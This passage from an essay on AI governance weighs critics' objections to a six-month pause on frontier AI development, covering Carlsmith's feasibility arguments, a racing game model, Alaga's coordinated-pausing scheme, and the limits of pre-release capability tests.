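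His argument is much weaker against using the time to build institutions. Regulators, inspections and certification were all on the institute's list, and people could have started designing them without a model that could hack. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of AI development. The statement says the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei signed it. If those tools were still missing more than three years after the institute's letter, there was useful work to do in 2023.

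### Infeasible or harmful in practice

Other critics would welcome a pause in an ideal world but doubt that a real one would work. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that only government intervention could realistically stop every team from building larger language models, and he thought intervening would be a mistake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes the risk seriously and wants the option to slow down. His 2026 essay gives a fuller account of the difficulties.

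Carlsmith begins with the ideal case, in which everyone complies and the pause has no side effects. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year. If safe superintelligence would end both, waiting another year is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations are given. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

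One problem with real pauses is that algorithms keep improving. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would match the leader in a little over two years. But this hardly matters for a six-month pause, because the project's methods would improve by a factor of about 1.7, bringing it from a tenth of the leader's level to about a sixth.

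Deciding when development may resume is also difficult. Within one country, a regulator can approve models it doesn't build, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. No comparable neutral body exists between the US and China. To judge whether an American model was safe, international inspectors would need to see how it worked, and the US would assume that the details would reach Beijing. If the two countries instead shared everything, the leader would lose its lead and any secret project would benefit too.

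Carlsmith worries most that governments could avoid these problems by merging all advanced AI development into a single project, or by letting one country enforce the rules through military dominance. Either would concentrate power dangerously. He also thinks advocates of a pause have been too reluctant to admit that it could give authoritarian countries an advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still opposes a full pause for similar reasons, and adds that he believes careful companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate.

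Most of these difficulties grow with the length of the pause. A voluntary six-month pause among a few companies needs no world authority and gives a secret project little time to catch up, whereas Yudkowsky's worldwide ban would face all of these difficulties. Lengthening a pause to satisfy Yudkowsky therefore makes Carlsmith's concerns more serious, but a shorter pause leaves less time for safety research. Carlsmith expects that a large coalition of countries could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, and that these would be the most useful years for that research.

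He also questions the assumption that rivals are bound to race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard comparison. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith's example is different. If your country rushes ahead alone, the chance of extinction is 50 percent. If your rival gets there first, it is 60 percent, and if neither rushes, it is 10 percent. Give extinction a value of 0 and survival in a world led by your country a value of 1:

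- If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5, and holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of a world that neither country leads.
- Holding back is then better if you value that shared world at more than 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 56 percent of a world you lead.
- If the rival rushes, holding back is worth at most 0.4, so you should rush too, provided that you can win.

The right choice depends on what each country expects the other to do, so evidence that a rival would keep an agreement can change the decision. Such evidence was mixed in 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. But the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. OpenAI paused training as well,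 which Axios traces to the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The pause shows that a company can stop briefly when it wants to, but it is weak evidence that rival governments could keep each other from resuming.

### Which evidence would answer which critic

Suppose a new survey convinced everyone that the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent rather than 10. Yudkowsky would find six months even less adequate. Cowen would have no new reason to expect the pause to end on time. Carlsmith might accept a more expensive or more intrusive agreement, but inspectors would be no better at finding secret research. The table lists evidence that would be relevant to each objection.

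| Objection to the six months | Raised by | Evidence that would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The value is arbitrary | Readers of the letter | A list of tasks, with the time that similar tasks have taken |
| It is too short | Yudkowsky | Cases in which a modest agreement led, or failed to lead, to a stronger one |
| It is mainly a symbol | Mowshowitz, who supported it as one | Whether companies that keep one agreement are more willing to make another |
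| It will not end on time | Cowen | How earlier moratoriums ended, and a safety test that a safe system can pass |
| It came too early | Amodei | What researchers can learn from models at each stage, and how long institutions take to build |
| It is infeasible or harmful | Carlsmith | Trials of inspections, and measurements of how fast algorithms improve without much compute |

Events can resolve objections that surveys cannot. Amodei changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face, both of which made the danger seem closer to him. But he answered his old question about what to do with extra time by pointing out that current models are extremely useful to study. A more frightening forecast in 2023 would not have answered that question.

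### Who owes a better number

A critic can reject the six-month figure and still support a pause. Yudkowsky and Ng both rejected it, but Yudkowsky wanted a far stricter limit and Ng wanted none. A legislator who counted both as opponents of pausing would have misunderstood Yudkowsky. Carlsmith challenges people who oppose any restraint while admitting that humanity's survival might require it. He writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in the cases where survival does require restraint.

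Whoever proposes a limit should justify it first, because the limit would stop companies from doing lawful work and delay that work's benefits to the public. The institute wanted developers to have to show that their systems were safe, but that is a separate burden. Someone can agree with that requirement and still ask why the pause should last six months.

Once a proposer has explained what the figure is for and what range of figures would serve that purpose, a critic who accepts the risk should offer a better figure or explain why there should be none. A critic who does neither is in effect defending the current policy without giving a reason to prefer its consequences.

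But it isn't always fair to demand an alternative. An engineer can show that a bridge will collapse even if she hasn't designed another one, and a critic who doesn't know how to prevent superintelligence can still show that inspectors couldn't enforce a cap. The demand is also unfair if the proposer hasn't given any reasons, because the critic would then have to do the proposer's work. Outsiders with sound objections also often lack information that developers have, such as their training compute, test results and plans, and may be unable to calculate a better number without it.

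This demand is most reasonable when made of people who have the information or have to make the decision. A senator who votes against a pause and a chief executive who keeps training models are both choosing what happens next. Amodei partly met the demand in November 2026 by suggesting a waiting period, though he offered it as an early outline rather than a finished rule.

Mowshowitz thought some critics of the letter demanded too much detail. In his view, people who won't sign until every detail is settled to their satisfaction will never manage to coordinate. That is a fair defence of a petition of about a page and a half that calls on people to start something, but it does not excuse vagueness in a bill with criminal penalties, because people have to know what the bill would forbid before they can obey it.

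### How a proposer can reply

If critics object that the exact number is arbitrary, the proposer can defend a range and concede that the choice within it is arbitrary. The institute partly conceded this when it admitted that the work would take more than six months. It could also have written that a few companies would need at least several months to negotiate, that rivals would need longer than that to catch up, and that it had picked six because the number was round. It would have needed evidence for both limits. This reply does not work against Yudkowsky, because he thinks the whole range is too low.

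If a critic shows that the range is wrong, the proposer should change the figure. The European Commission did so when it raised its draft threshold for general-purpose models tenfold, reportedly after looking at existing models. Such a revision makes the proposal more credible, because readers can see what changed the proposer's mind. But the senators who halved the length of the proposed bar on state AI laws did it to win votes, and a proposer who makes a concession like that should admit that it is a compromise.

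The proposer can also replace the figure with an exit condition, which is the natural answer to critics who doubt that the work will fit into a fixed time. The institute moved in this direction in its October 2025 statement, which gives conditions for lifting a ban but no number of months.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga, 2023) had set out a more specific scheme six months after the letter. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Each time a model fails, its developer pauses certain research, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. They analyse the capability, put safeguards in place, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The pause would begin only after a model had shown dangerous capabilities, so it would also meet much of Amodei's objection about timing.

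Alaga's scheme depends heavily on its tests, because a model that passed too easy a test would never trigger a pause. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, an outside group called ARC examined whether the model could pose an existential threat. Mowshowitz considered the examination a useful rehearsal but thought it had little chance of catching a real danger. The version ARC tested was substantially less capable than the final model, and less than two weeks after the release OpenAI gave GPT-4 plug-ins, which let it use other software. Someone still has to choose the tests, decide what result counts as a failure, and justify both choices.

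*Pacing the Frontier* has neither a duration nor an exit condition. Its signatories asked only for "the option to buy time", which Amodei could support although he rejects a pause. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI safety commentator Daniel Eth compares AI development to a car. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means refusing to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. A proposal to pace specifies no length, so it avoids every objection to the length of a pause. But a government with the tools to control the pace would still have to choose a speed between 65 and 10,000. Four months after the statement appeared, Amodei was already suggesting a wait of 60 to 90 days.
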